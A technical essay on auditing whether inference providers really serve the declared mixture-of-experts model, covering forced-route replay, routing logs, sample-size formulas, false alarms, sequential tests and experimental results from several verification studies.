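A match for one expert proves only that this expert produces the recorded output from the recorded input. Suppose a provider answers users with a small model and separately feeds made-up vectors to the genuine expert 17, recording the outputs. Forced-route replay would match every time, even though none of these computations helped answer a user's question.

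The records therefore have to form a chain from the prompt to the answer. A lookup table in the weights converts the prompt's tokens into the vectors that enter the first layer. Each block's output has to be the next block's input, and the last vector has to lead to the token in the answer. When the model picks tokens at random, checking this last step also requires the random numbers it used.

In Lim and Yong's design, neighboring blocks share one committed record of the vectors that pass between them, so the provider can't show one version as the output of layer 19 and another as the input of layer 20. The verifier always checks the first and last blocks, as well as the random sample. In a test on GPT-2, changing one token of the answer after the evidence was complete made verification fail.

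Checking the first and last blocks doesn't verify the blocks between them. A provider can invent the vectors leaving layer 19 and run everything after that correctly. The first block then fits the prompt and the last block fits the answer. Only the block that should have produced the invented vectors is wrong, and the verifier finds the error only by drawing that block. If the provider instead changes the vectors at one point and leaves the later records alone, the blocks on both sides are wrong because they share the changed record, so the verifier has two chances to find the error.

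Replaying the whole model leaves no such gap within a request, since the verifier computes every vector from the prompt. It still provides no evidence about requests outside the sample.

### Problems with Fields's version

Fields proposes running the replay on the routing GPU, which avoids the storage problem because that GPU still has the token's vector. This is a sensible way for an honest provider to find faulty memory or a bad network link. But the provider's own software picks the sample, runs the test and reports the result, so a dishonest provider can report a match regardless of the result.

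Even a test run honestly could miss an altered expert. Fields does not say where the routing GPU gets its copy of the expert's weights. If the copy comes from the expert's own GPU, the test compares the altered expert with itself. The copy should come from files that match the published hash. The test also has no margin check, so it would pass a token that went to the wrong experts.

The rule for logging routes has a different flaw. At the middle conformance level, Fields requires providers to log at least 1% of tokens, and he recommends choosing them by position, "not random sampling". A provider that logs every hundredth token knows in advance which tokens an auditor can examine. It can use eight experts for those and four for the rest, which keeps 99% of the savings and leaves a log full of correct routes. Drawing the spot checks at random from this log wouldn't help, because the provider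 knew that any entry in it might be examined.

If the provider processed earlier tokens with too few experts, this would leave some trace, because each logged token's attention draws on those earlier tokens. But the log contains expert numbers and mixing weights, not vectors, so a verifier would have to replay the whole model and look for unexplained shifts in the mixing weights to find the trace.

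Fields wants the selection to be reproducible so that an auditor can confirm that the provider logged the right tokens. Random selection can also be reproducible. After the provider commits, the verifier publishes a random number, and both sides hash it together with each token's position. The tokens whose hash is divisible by 100 form the sample. Anyone can repeat the selection later, but nobody can predict it before the number is published. Until then, the provider has to record every token's route.

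The margin test needs the competing experts' scores, so it also can't use Fields's shortcut of checking only one expert's sigmoid score. For example, an expert with a selection score of 0.62 belongs in the top eight only if no more than seven experts in the selected groups score higher.

A verifier needs the scores of all the competing experts to confirm a selection in both DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, so the contrast Fields draws with Mixtral's scoring function, softmax, matters less than he suggests. Softmax divides every score by a common total, which doesn't change their order. A verifier can therefore rank Mixtral's experts by the raw product u · eᵢ, which depends on one expert at a time, as DeepSeek-V3's scores do. Checking one expert alone also wouldn't save much. DeepSeek-V3's router has 1.8 million weights per layer, one twenty-fourth as many as a single expert, so a verifier that can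 replay an expert can easily hold the whole router.

Finally, Fields's misplaced bias can produce large false margins. He writes sigmoid(u · eᵢ + bᵢ) where the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* has sigmoid(u · eᵢ) + bᵢ. Suppose two experts compete for a token's last place:

| Expert | u · eᵢ | Bias | DeepSeek's selection score | Fields's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | −0.20 | 0.700 | 0.881 |
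| B | 0.4 | +0.15 | 0.749 | 0.634 |

DeepSeek's router correctly chooses B. A verifier using Fields's formula would expect A and find a margin of about 0.25, far beyond a tolerance of 0.01.

### The size of the routing log

A DeepSeek-V3 token has 58 × 8 = 464 expert numbers in its route. With 256 experts per layer, each number fits in one byte, so the expert numbers take up 464 bytes. The actual size depends on the encoding:

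| Encoding | Bytes per token |
|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum if all sets of eight experts are equally likely | 352 |
| 8 bits per expert number | 464 |
| 16 bits per expert number | 928 |
| 8 bits per expert number and 16 bits per mixing weight | 1,392 |
| 32 bits per expert number | 1,856 |

According to vLLM's *routed experts replay* documentation, the engine can return 16-bit expert numbers for every token of the prompt and the answer. It moves these numbers internally as 32-bit values, then stores them in a smaller format suited to the number of experts, according to vLLM's *routed experts capturer* page. Guo and colleagues estimate that their own records take about 1 kilobyte per token for the largest open models, close to the size that 16-bit numbers would give.

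A provider processing a billion tokens a day would produce about 0.93 terabytes of 16-bit routes daily, or 84 terabytes over Fields's 90-day retention period. The vectors between layers would take almost a thousand times as much space. A provider could therefore keep routes for months but would probably delete the vectors soon after each answer. After that, a verifier would have to replay the whole model to check a route.

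## How many samples are enough?

A random sample reveals a deviation only if it includes an item the provider altered and the check detects the alteration. An item can be a response, a token or a single expert's computation. The chance of revealing a deviation depends on the share of items that are altered (a), the chance that a check detects an altered item (d), and the number of checks (n).

### The detection formula

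One check lands on an altered item with probability a and recognizes it with probability d, so it finds the deviation with probability ad and misses it with probability 1 − ad. If the checks are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − ad)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − ad)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, this has to equal 0.95, which gives:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ad)

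When ad is small, n is close to 3/(ad).

Guo and colleagues give an example in which the provider cheats on 10% of requests and a check detects only 1% of the altered responses, slightly below the lowest detection rate in their main tests. In this case, ad is 0.001 and the formula gives 2,995 checks. So even a weak check can work, although the example assumes that the check never flags an honest response and that the provider can't predict which responses the auditor will check.

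Total traffic does not appear in the formula, because the chance that a random draw hits an altered response depends only on the share of altered responses. If that share is 10% and the check always recognizes altered responses, the verifier needs 29 checks whether there are a thousand responses or a billion. The number falls a little for very small totals, because the verifier never draws the same response twice. Lim and Yong's exact formula for this case gives 25 checks for a hundred responses.

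The relative overhead of the proofs depends on traffic. In tests by Guo and colleagues, proving one response took up to 900 times as long as generating it. At that rate, 3,000 proofs would take as long as generating 2.7 million responses. That is 0.27% of the daily load for a service handling a billion requests a day, but 27 times the daily load for one handling 100,000.

The required number rises quickly as the altered share falls:

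| What the provider altered | Share (a) | Checks for 95% if d = 1 | Checks for 95% if d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every response | 1 | 1 | 299 |
| One response in 10 | 0.1 | 29 | 2,995 |
| One response in 100 | 0.01 | 299 | About 30,000 |
| Ten responses in a million | 0.00001 | About 300,000 | About 30 million |

### Choosing what to sample

The share of altered items depends on what the verifier counts as one item. Suppose one of DeepSeek-V3's 14,848 routed experts has changed weights, tokens use all experts equally, and a check always recognizes the altered expert's output. If the verifier samples single expert computations, one in 14,848 involves the altered expert, so the verifier needs about 44,500 samples to detect the change with 95% confidence.

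If the verifier replays whole tokens, it needs far fewer samples. Each token uses eight of the 256 experts in a layer, so one token in 32 reaches the altered expert, and 95 tokens are enough. But each token contains 464 expert computations, so the verifier replays 44,080 in total, which is about as much work as sampling the computations individually.

Newer models require more samples, whether the checker samples single expert computations or whole tokens. According to *ISER-MoE* (2026), a paper on balancing load between experts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 mixture-of-experts layers with 384 experts each and uses six per token. Finding one altered expert among its 23,424 would take about 70,200 single expert computations or 191 whole tokens.

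Replaying a token also means processing all the tokens before it, because attention uses them. If the 95 sampled tokens come from the middle of 95 different thousand-token answers, the verifier has to process about 47,500 tokens. Sampling single expert computations avoids this extra processing, but only if the provider has stored their inputs and outputs.

For this deviation, the verifier can improve on purely random draws by reading the committed routes and checking one randomly chosen computation from each expert. That takes 14,848 checks, a third as many, and is certain to include the altered expert. If experts have duplicates, the verifier needs one check per copy.

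### Unequal use and related tokens

Real models don't use all experts equally. The biases in DeepSeek-V3's router reduce the imbalance over the training data, but a particular customer's requests may still go to some experts more often than others.

In other models, some experts are used far more often than others. In *Patterns behind Chaos*, Yu, Guan and colleagues (2025) recorded which experts four large models used over more than 24,000 requests. In one layer of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, some experts were used over 16 times as often as average. *TopoEP* (2026) reports that in most layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a few experts get several times an even share of the tokens, while others get few or none.

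For DeepSeek-V3, the number of tokens to replay changes as follows:

| Use of the altered expert | Tokens that reach it | Tokens to replay for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the even share | 31% | 8 |
| Even share | 3.1% | 95 |
| One tenth of the even share | 0.31% | 958 |
| One hundredth of the even share | 0.031% | 9,585 |

A verifier that doesn't know which expert is altered can't rely on the average share of tokens per expert. Suppose half of the experts get 1.9 times an even share and the other half get 0.1 times an even share. If the altered expert is equally likely to be any of them, replaying 95 tokens finds it 63% of the time, compared with 95% if every expert got an even share.

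Tokens in the same answer tend to use the same experts, so they are not independent samples. Yu and colleagues found that adjacent tokens often use the same expert in the deeper layers they examined. Expert use also depends on the subject and the language. When they gave Llama 4 the same exam questions in Chinese and English, only two of the experts that were popular across subjects in Chinese were also among the most used in English. *PROBE* (2026), a paper on faster serving, describes expert popularity shifting as the meaning of the generated text changes.

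Suppose only a quarter of answers use the altered expert, and one token in eight uses it in those answers, so one token in 32 uses it overall. Sampling one token from each of 95 answers gives a 95% chance of including at least one that uses the expert, but sampling 95 tokens from one answer gives only about a 25% chance, because that answer probably doesn't use the expert at all.

The verifier would do better to replay whole answers than scattered tokens. Eleven answers are enough for 95% confidence. If each has a thousand tokens, the verifier processes 11,000 tokens instead of the 47,500 needed for scattered ones. The answers should cover different subjects and languages, since a sample of English questions could miss an expert used mainly for Chinese.

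The n in the formula should therefore count separate answers. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) identify a model by asking it for random numbers and strings. They count requests rather than the symbols within a response, because each symbol depends on the earlier ones. Similarly, Lim and Yong note that their system can prove twelve requests together, but that these count as one audit because they share one random draw.

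### Rare and targeted changes

Suppose a service answers a million requests a day, the provider alters ten of the answers, and the verifier checks a random 1%. Even if every check is perfect, the chance that the sample includes any of the ten is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, so a provider that stops after one day will probably never be caught. If it alters ten answers a day for 30 days, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 95%.

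To reach 95% confidence within the day, the verifier would have to check 26% of all requests. To catch a single altered answer with the same confidence, it would have to check 95% of them. In these cases the number of checks grows with traffic, because a fixed number of altered answers makes up a smaller share of the requests as traffic increases.

The same problem arises within a single answer. For Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong's test drew three of 161 blocks at random, so a single false block had a 1.9% chance of being drawn. They calculate that 160 independent audits of the same fault would give 95% confidence, but if the verifier audits an answer only once, the chance remains 1.9%.

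A provider can also choose which answers to alter. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider whose chance of substituting another model depends on the prompt. If a provider alters answers for only one customer, an auditor who sends its own test prompts, as Guo and colleagues propose, will never see an altered answer, so a is zero for that auditor and no number of checks will reveal the substitution. The sample has to come from customers' real requests, so the verifier will read some of them.

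### Weighted sampling

A verifier can check some requests more often than others. Suppose 10,000 of the million daily requests concern sensitive subjects, such as medicine or computer security, and the verifier can afford 10,000 checks. It could spend half of them on the sensitive requests and half on the rest:

| Sampling method | Chance of catching ten altered sensitive answers | Chance of catching ten altered ordinary answers |
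|---|---|---|
| 1% of all requests | 10% | 10% |
| 50% of sensitive requests, 0.5% of the rest | 99.9% | 5% |

Checking sensitive requests more often leaves fewer checks for everything else, and a provider that knows the sampling rates can move its changes to the requests that the verifier rarely checks. The verifier should therefore keep a minimum sampling rate for every category. It also has to classify the requests itself, since the provider could label an altered medical answer as ordinary. To do this, it has to read many more private prompts, especially sensitive ones.

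Similar limits apply when the verifier gives some layers more weight than others. *TensorCommitments* considers a verifier that draws a layer with probability p and then checks k values in it, of which a share ρ are wrong. The chance of detection through that layer is at least:

p × [1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

This bound never rises above p, however many values the verifier checks. If the verifier draws a layer in only 2% of audits, checking that layer thoroughly can't make up for the 98% of audits in which it isn't checked at all.

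Weighting the sample toward little-used experts takes less computation. An expert with a hundredth of the even share handles one token in 3,200, and at 464 bytes per token the verifier can search a log of that length almost instantly. But the provider must still have the input and output vectors for the chosen token. The verifier should also base the sampling weights on the routes in the current commitment, because *UltraEP* (2026), another paper on load balancing, found that the most used experts change from one batch to the next. A little-used expert also affects few users, so the verifier should check it more often only if rare but serious failures are a concern.

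### False alarms

Repeated checks also increase the chance of accusing an honest provider. If a check wrongly flags an honest response with probability f, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 0.1% and 3,000 checks, that chance is 95%, the same as the chance of catching the cheating provider in Guo and colleagues' example.

Guo and colleagues estimate that the false-alarm rate f is below 0.001% (1 in 100,000). None of the few thousand honest responses in their tests set off a false alarm, so they used a statistical model of extreme values to estimate f. By the detection formula, if f were 0.1%, 3,000 honest checks would produce at least one false alarm 95% of the time, so seeing none is good evidence that f is below 0.1%. Showing directly that f is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 honest checks with no false alarm.

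Even if their estimate is right, 3,000 checks a day would produce a false alarm on about 3% of days, or around 11 days a year. They therefore reject the provider only at the fourth flag in a day. At their estimated rate, an honest provider would be rejected less than once in ten million days. This threshold also makes cheating harder to catch. A provider that cheats on 10% of requests, with d = 0.01, now has about a 35% chance of being caught on any one day instead of 95%. The chance of catching it at least once reaches 95% after a week.

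False alarms add the most checks when cheating is rare. If honest responses never cause flags, halving the share of altered responses doubles the number of checks needed. In one test on commercial models, Zhang and colleagues needed about 8, 16, 32 and 64 requests when the share of substituted responses was 40, 20, 10 and 5%. If honest responses also cause flags, the verifier has to show that there are more flags than honest responses alone would cause. Zhang and colleagues show that the number of checks then grows with the square of 1/a, where a is the share of altered responses, so a share ten times smaller needs about a hundred times as many checks.

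The false-alarm rate also depends on which honest configurations the verifier used for calibration. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for detecting substitution from a model's outputs, had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% per audit on the honest services tested. The rate rose when the calibration data left out some configurations.

### Tests that run for months

An auditor who runs a new test every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 79% chance of accusing an honest provider within 30 days. Lowering the daily false-alarm rate fixes this if the auditor knows in advance how long the audit will last. A sequential test limits the overall chance of a false alarm even if the audit has no planned end.

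*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one type, which keeps a running score. The score starts at 1, and after each check the auditor multiplies it by the probability of the result if the provider is cheating, divided by the probability if it is honest. Suppose an honest provider gets one flag per 10,000 checks and a cheating provider gets one per 1,000:

- After a flag, multiply the score by 0.001/0.0001 = 10.
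- After a clean check, multiply it by 0.999/0.9999 ≈ 0.9991.
- Raise the alarm if the score reaches 100.

By Ville's inequality, an honest provider's score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the audit runs. In general, a limit of 1/α keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most α. In this example, three flags within about 2,550 checks raise the alarm, and a cheating provider would reach the limit after about 4,000 checks on average.

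The guarantee holds only if honest providers are flagged at most once per 10,000 checks, so the auditor should choose a cautious figure for this rate. Estimating the probabilities from data makes the guarantee less certain.

Sequential tests also remain valid if the auditor uses earlier results to decide what to check next or when to stop, according to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026). After one suspicious response, the auditor can examine similar ones more closely without invalidating the result, as long as the assumed honest flag rate also applies to them.

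A long honest record can delay the detection of later cheating. After 100,000 checks of an honest provider, the score in the example would typically be around e⁻⁶⁷. If the provider then began to cheat, the score would need about 50,000 more checks to reach 100. The same paper mentions a variant for detecting changes over time, called an e-detector, which keeps starting new scores so that past honesty doesn't hide new cheating. However, it limits how often false alarms occur, not the chance that one ever occurs.

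### Why small samples can deter cost-cutting

Guo and colleagues argue that small samples are enough to catch a provider that cheats to save money. Each cheaper response saves very little, so the provider has to cheat often. They therefore assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests.

A penalty makes this argument stronger. Suppose a service costs $100,000 a day to run, using fewer experts on every request would save $25,000 of that, and the penalty for being caught is $1 million. With only three checks a day and d = 0.01, a provider that always cheats has about a 3% chance of being caught each day, so its expected daily penalty is about $29,700. A provider that cheats on a tenth of requests saves $2,500 a day and faces an expected daily penalty of about $3,000. Both lose money on average, even though it would take an average of about 34 days to catch the first and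 about 11 months to catch the second.

This calculation assumes that a single flag proves cheating. If the auditor tolerates three flags a day to avoid false alarms, three daily checks can never lead to a penalty. A real audit would need either a check with almost no false alarms or many more samples.

The argument also fails when one altered answer is valuable in itself. Suppose someone would gain $50,000 by changing one answer, perhaps to insert a security flaw into a customer's code. With 1% sampling and the same penalty, the expected cost is only $10,000. An intruder or a rogue employee might not pay the company's penalty. Guo and colleagues limit their claims to providers motivated by money and exclude attacks that increase the cost of computation.

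Protection against a single consequential change has to cover every item. Trusted software can detect an altered expert by hashing all the weights in GPU memory, regardless of which tokens the verifier samples. To detect an altered answer, the user needs a way to demand proof of that particular answer. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for checking bills. The provider's receipt for each request includes a commitment to the records needed for a proof, and the provider generates the proof only if an auditor asks for it. In a test with eight requests, postponing the proofs cut the added waiting time from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds. This works for a single altered answer only if someone suspects it while the provider still has the records.

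## What have spot checks detected in experiments?

The number of checks a verifier needs depends on the chance that one check detects an altered item, and only experiments can measure that chance. Karvonen and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, replaying whole answers with the declared weights to see how small a deviation they could detect.

### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

At each step, a language model produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Most serving engines, including vLLM, add a random number to each logit and output the token with the highest sum. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. A verifier that knows the seed can add the same random numbers to its own logits and should nearly always get the same token.

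Suppose the verifier's three highest sums are 3.3, 3.1 and 1.3. The gap is zero if the provider's answer contains the first token, 0.2 if it contains the second, and 2.0 if it contains the third. Rounding could explain a gap of 0.2 but is unlikely to cause one of 2.0. Karvonen and colleagues call this gap the Token-DiFR score. They cap very large gaps, average the scores over many tokens, and compare the average with a threshold based on honest runs. The provider sends only its answer, but both sides must agree on the seed and the sampling procedure.

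The tests covered two dense models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each configuration answered 2,000 chat prompts with up to 512 tokens per answer. The paper reports about a million tokens per configuration, but its tables list 380,000 to 810,000. The reference setup ran vLLM on NVIDIA H200 GPUs with 16-bit weights. The researchers compared it with honest runs on other setups and with four deliberate faults: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache for earlier tokens' attention data, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 (making token choice slightly more random), and the wrong seed.

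They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a batch of altered tokens scores higher than a batch of honest ones. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The results below for Qwen3-30B-A3B use a stricter version, which counts only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches:

| Fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
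| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.792 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.537 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The paper's abstract gives an ordinary AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but the stricter AUC at 300 tokens is 0.977. The difference matters to an auditor who repeats the test often and needs to keep false alarms rare. The researchers drew each batch at random from all the answers. Tokens within one answer are more alike, so a single 1,000-token answer may provide less evidence than the table suggests.

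A further test simulated a rare software bug in which the sampler ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the two most probable tokens. Averaging the scores did not reveal the bug on Qwen3-30B-A3B, because normal variation in the other 99% of tokens hid it. When the researchers set all but the most extreme scores to zero before averaging, they separated the buggy runs perfectly with 10,000 tokens. The best way to combine scores therefore depends on the fault, and they recommend running several detectors at once.

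The experiments also tested whether a provider could hide a fault. A simpler method, cross-entropy, measures how improbable the answer's tokens are under the verifier's model and needs no seed. A provider running a 4-bit model can defeat it by lowering the temperature until the average cross-entropy looks normal. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the method's detection performance to near chance. Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model, because fixing the seed usually leaves only one valid token at each step.

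### Why mismatched GPUs hide small faults

The failure to detect the temperature change comes from the honest runs used for comparison. Karvonen and colleagues pooled vLLM runs on H200s and on older A100 GPUs, so that the verifier would accept either. The next table shows how large the gaps got in each run. One token in a thousand had a gap above the value shown:

| Run | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
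|---|---|---|
| Honest, one H200 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Honest, four H200s | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Honest, one A100 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Honest, one H200 with Hugging Face software | 5.24 | 0.12 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 8-bit cache | 1.80 | 1.11 |
| 4-bit weights | 3.07 | 2.69 |

On Llama, every honest run has smaller gaps than every faulty one. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, moving an honest run to an A100 causes much larger gaps than changing the temperature, so a threshold that accepts the A100 run will also accept the temperature change. About 97% of the honest A100 tokens matched the verifier's choice, compared with 99% at the wrong temperature. The 4-bit weights are still distinguishable because they change more tokens (only 93% matched), and capping the largest gaps gives these frequent, moderate differences more influence on the average.

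When the provider and verifier both used the reference setup, about 99.9% of tokens matched, and a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change. A verifier of a mixture-of-experts model should therefore use the same type of GPU and software as the provider if it can.

The researchers could not tell whether the extra variation came from the mixture-of-experts design or from the current software for it. Changes in expert selection are a plausible cause, because the verifier selected experts with its own router. In the earlier comparison of SGLang and Megatron, making one engine use the other's routes halved the divergence between their output probabilities. Using the provider's recorded routes might also narrow the gaps here, but the DiFR experiments did not test this.

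Calibration also requires deciding which setups count as honest. The Hugging Face run used the correct weights at the correct precision, yet its largest gaps exceeded those of the 4-bit model. Adding it to the honest pool made the 8-bit cache hard to detect, though not the 4-bit weights or the wrong seed. The researchers left it out of their main results because they considered its behavior too different to treat as noise. A customer might reasonably agree, but the provider needs to know this before the audit. The researchers also suggest a simpler approach, which is to run one reference setup, make a small known change to it, such as an 8-bit cache, and flag any provider that deviates by more than that.

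### Fingerprints of the internal values

A token provides little information when the provider and verifier both choose the same one, so Karvonen and colleagues also compared the vectors inside the model. Each side multiplies a token's internal vector by the same random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a fingerprint of 1 to 64 numbers. The provider sends its fingerprint to the verifier, which measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a large difference between the full vectors usually shows up in the fingerprints.

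On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this method, called Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly with four tokens and the 8-bit cache with 16. It does not need a shared seed, but it does not check how the provider chose the tokens. Under the 1% limit, it did no better than guessing at detecting the wrong seed or temperature.

Karvonen and colleagues mainly compared Activation-DiFR with TOPLOC, which records the largest values in the final layer. They report that TOPLOC's original fixed threshold, intended for all models, does not detect small deviations such as quantization, so they fitted new thresholds to both kinds of fingerprint for a fairer comparison. When the provider and verifier both used H200s, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit cache with a strict AUC of 0.999, and TOPLOC needed 0.56. When the provider used an A100 and the verifier an H200, Activation-DiFR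 needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

A provider can get past either kind of fingerprint by writing the answer with a small model, feeding that text through the declared model, and sending the genuine fingerprints that result. The paper argues that this removes the savings, because the provider still has to run the declared model. But it also states that reading text in one pass often has three to five times the throughput of generating it, so the provider could still save money if the small model is cheap enough. To prevent this, the researchers recommend using fingerprints together with the token check.

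### Five public services

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company the same 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, a setting that needs no seed because the model always outputs its most probable token. Groq's scores fell between those of the 16-bit reference and a copy with an 8-bit cache, which is consistent with its advertised service. SiliconFlow advertised 8-bit weights and scored close to the 8-bit reference.

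Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation template with a different system prompt, which partly explains their results and doesn't involve the weights. The researchers did not separate this effect from other possible causes. The verifier therefore has to know the exact text that enters the model, including any the provider adds, before it can interpret a high score.

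This test is easy to repeat for any open model, but a provider can pass it by running the declared model only when a customer asks for temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B is a dense model, so the results are not evidence about routing in commercial services.

### Fixing the recorded choices before comparing

Guo and colleagues avoid much of the noise from near-ties by extending forced-route replay to the output tokens. They treat expert and token choices alike, as discrete decisions based on scores, and impose both during the replay. A trusted program reruns the answer with a 32-bit version of the committed model and measures how far the provider's committed scores are from the recomputed ones. The auditor receives only the distribution of these distances.

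One of their measures is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% in one run and 58% and 42% in the other, the distance is 0.12. The experiments compared honest 16-bit runs with 8-bit ones:

| Model | Distances above 0.1, honest | Distances above 0.1, 8-bit | 8-bit responses flagged | Throughput loss | Proof time, relative to answering |
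|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B (dense) | 0.017% | 1.7% | 5.3–9.7% | 0.3% | 400× |
| Qwen3-32B (dense) | 0.17% | 4.8% | 1.3–3.6% | 0.3% | 400× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (experts) | 0.074% | 5.5% | 2.0–5.0% | 0.9% | 900× |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (experts) | 0.0066% | 1.6% | 3.0–10.3% | 1.0% | 800× |

The ranges in the fourth column cover three sets of questions, one on mathematics and two on general knowledge. With the recorded choices fixed, honest runs of the mixture-of-experts models had fewer large distances than those of the dense Qwen3-32B. This suggests that route changes cause much of the extra noise in such models. However, all the runs used the same type of GPU, so they do not show whether fixing the routes would remove the mismatch between A100s and H200s.

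The flag rates are low largely because of how the researchers set two thresholds. A response is flagged if more than a set share of its distances exceed a set size. The researchers considered only pairs of thresholds that flagged at least 5% of 8-bit responses in a calibration set, then chose the pair with the lowest estimated false-alarm rate. Raising that minimum from 5% to 7% increased the flag rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B on new prompts from 3.6% to 5.2%, but it also increased the estimated false-alarm rate from about one in a million to four in a million.

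A low flag rate is workable if, as the method assumes, a dishonest provider alters at least 10% of responses and can't recognize the auditor's prompts. Ignoring false alarms, if checks flag 2% of altered responses, catching the provider with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 checks. The researchers measured the flag rates in experiments and used them to calculate the overall chance of catching a provider.

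Replacing a model with a smaller one was easier to detect. The same test flagged 42 to 99% of responses when LLaMA3-8B replaced the 70B model or Qwen3-14B replaced Qwen3-32B. Guo and colleagues did not test this kind of replacement on mixture-of-experts models because the larger ones cost too much to run.

The proofs in the experiments were reruns inside Intel's TDX, a TEE on an ordinary processor, which is why a proof takes hundreds of times as long as an answer. The method avoids only the need for TEEs on GPUs, although the abstract describes it as working "without trusted hardware".

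### Audits that see only the text

Both methods above need the provider to either share a seed or keep records for normal traffic. Without that cooperation, an auditor has to work from the text alone. Cai and colleagues tested several text-only methods against a provider that mixes genuine and substituted answers.

Model equality testing collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy, then measures how often tokens at the same position match, both within each group and between the two. If both groups come from the same model, shuffling the answers between them should make little difference. Cai and colleagues used 25 prompts from Wikipedia and mixed in answers from an 8-bit version of the model. When the 8-bit version supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. On smaller models, it usually missed the 8-bit version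 even when that version supplied every answer.

Other text-based checks also had problems. Reducing the weights of five models from their original precision to 8 bits changed their scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by less than half a point. A system prompt could make a model claim to be Meta's LLaMA. When the team compared 100 answers at temperature zero from several commercial services with answers from local copies, none matched exactly.

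*API-TAIL*, from October 2026, does better against a provider that answers some requests with a different model. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model but only text from the provider. The method has three steps:

1. Score each answer by how improbable its tokens are under the advertised model, compared with the model's own typical answers. The unit is the standard deviation.
2. Adjust the assumed temperature so that the scores of the whole batch average out near zero. This removes most of the effect of the provider's undisclosed settings, which shift all answers together.
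3. Count the answers that still score above 3, and flag the provider if there are more than an honest service would produce.

The threshold comes from local runs under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, it allows seven unusual ones out of 200. Some providers discourage repetition by penalizing tokens the model has already used. When the researchers left these penalties out of the calibration, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service rose from 3.5% to 26.9%.

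The evaluation simulated substitution by mixing real answers from cheaper or older models with genuine ones. It had 16 combinations of advertised model, substitute and type of request. The table shows the median chance of detection over these combinations:

| Share of responses substituted | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31% | 55% | 82% |
| 10% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
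| 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The medians don't reflect some cases in which spot checks often missed a substitution. When 10% of short answers came from the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, instead of Qwen3.8-27B, an audit of 200 requests had a 33% or 42% chance of detecting the substitution, depending on who served the older model. For long answers from the developer's own platform, the chance of detection stayed at or below 7% however many requests the auditor sent. An audit of 200 requests costs under 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU.

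This success does not extend to quantization. *API-TAIL* counts 8-bit and 4-bit weights as legitimate configurations, so it is designed to tolerate quantization, which the replay methods are designed to catch. The advertised models in the study are Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and mixture-of-experts models appear as substitutes.

### What has been tested at the level of experts

None of these four studies tested swapping one expert, lowering the number of experts per token, or sending tokens to experts the router had not chosen. The two replay studies include mixture-of-experts models, but the faults they introduced affect the whole model or the final choice of token. Guo and colleagues come closest, because their proof also includes a distance that measures how well the recomputed router scores support the recorded experts. They plot the distribution of these distances but don't test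 the measure on a provider that overrides its router.

The effect of using fewer experts is at least known. Kim, Soro and Hwang (2026), in *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with eight, four and two experts per token. Their aim was to make models cheaper to run, not to detect cheating. They also tried a correction that rescales each layer's output to its usual range:

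| Benchmark | 8 experts | 4 experts | 4 experts, corrected | 2 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.9% | 70.7% | 75.6% | 28.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.0% | 74.2% | 87.5% | 1.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.2% | 38.0% | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.8% | 66.5% | 72.6% | 0.6% |

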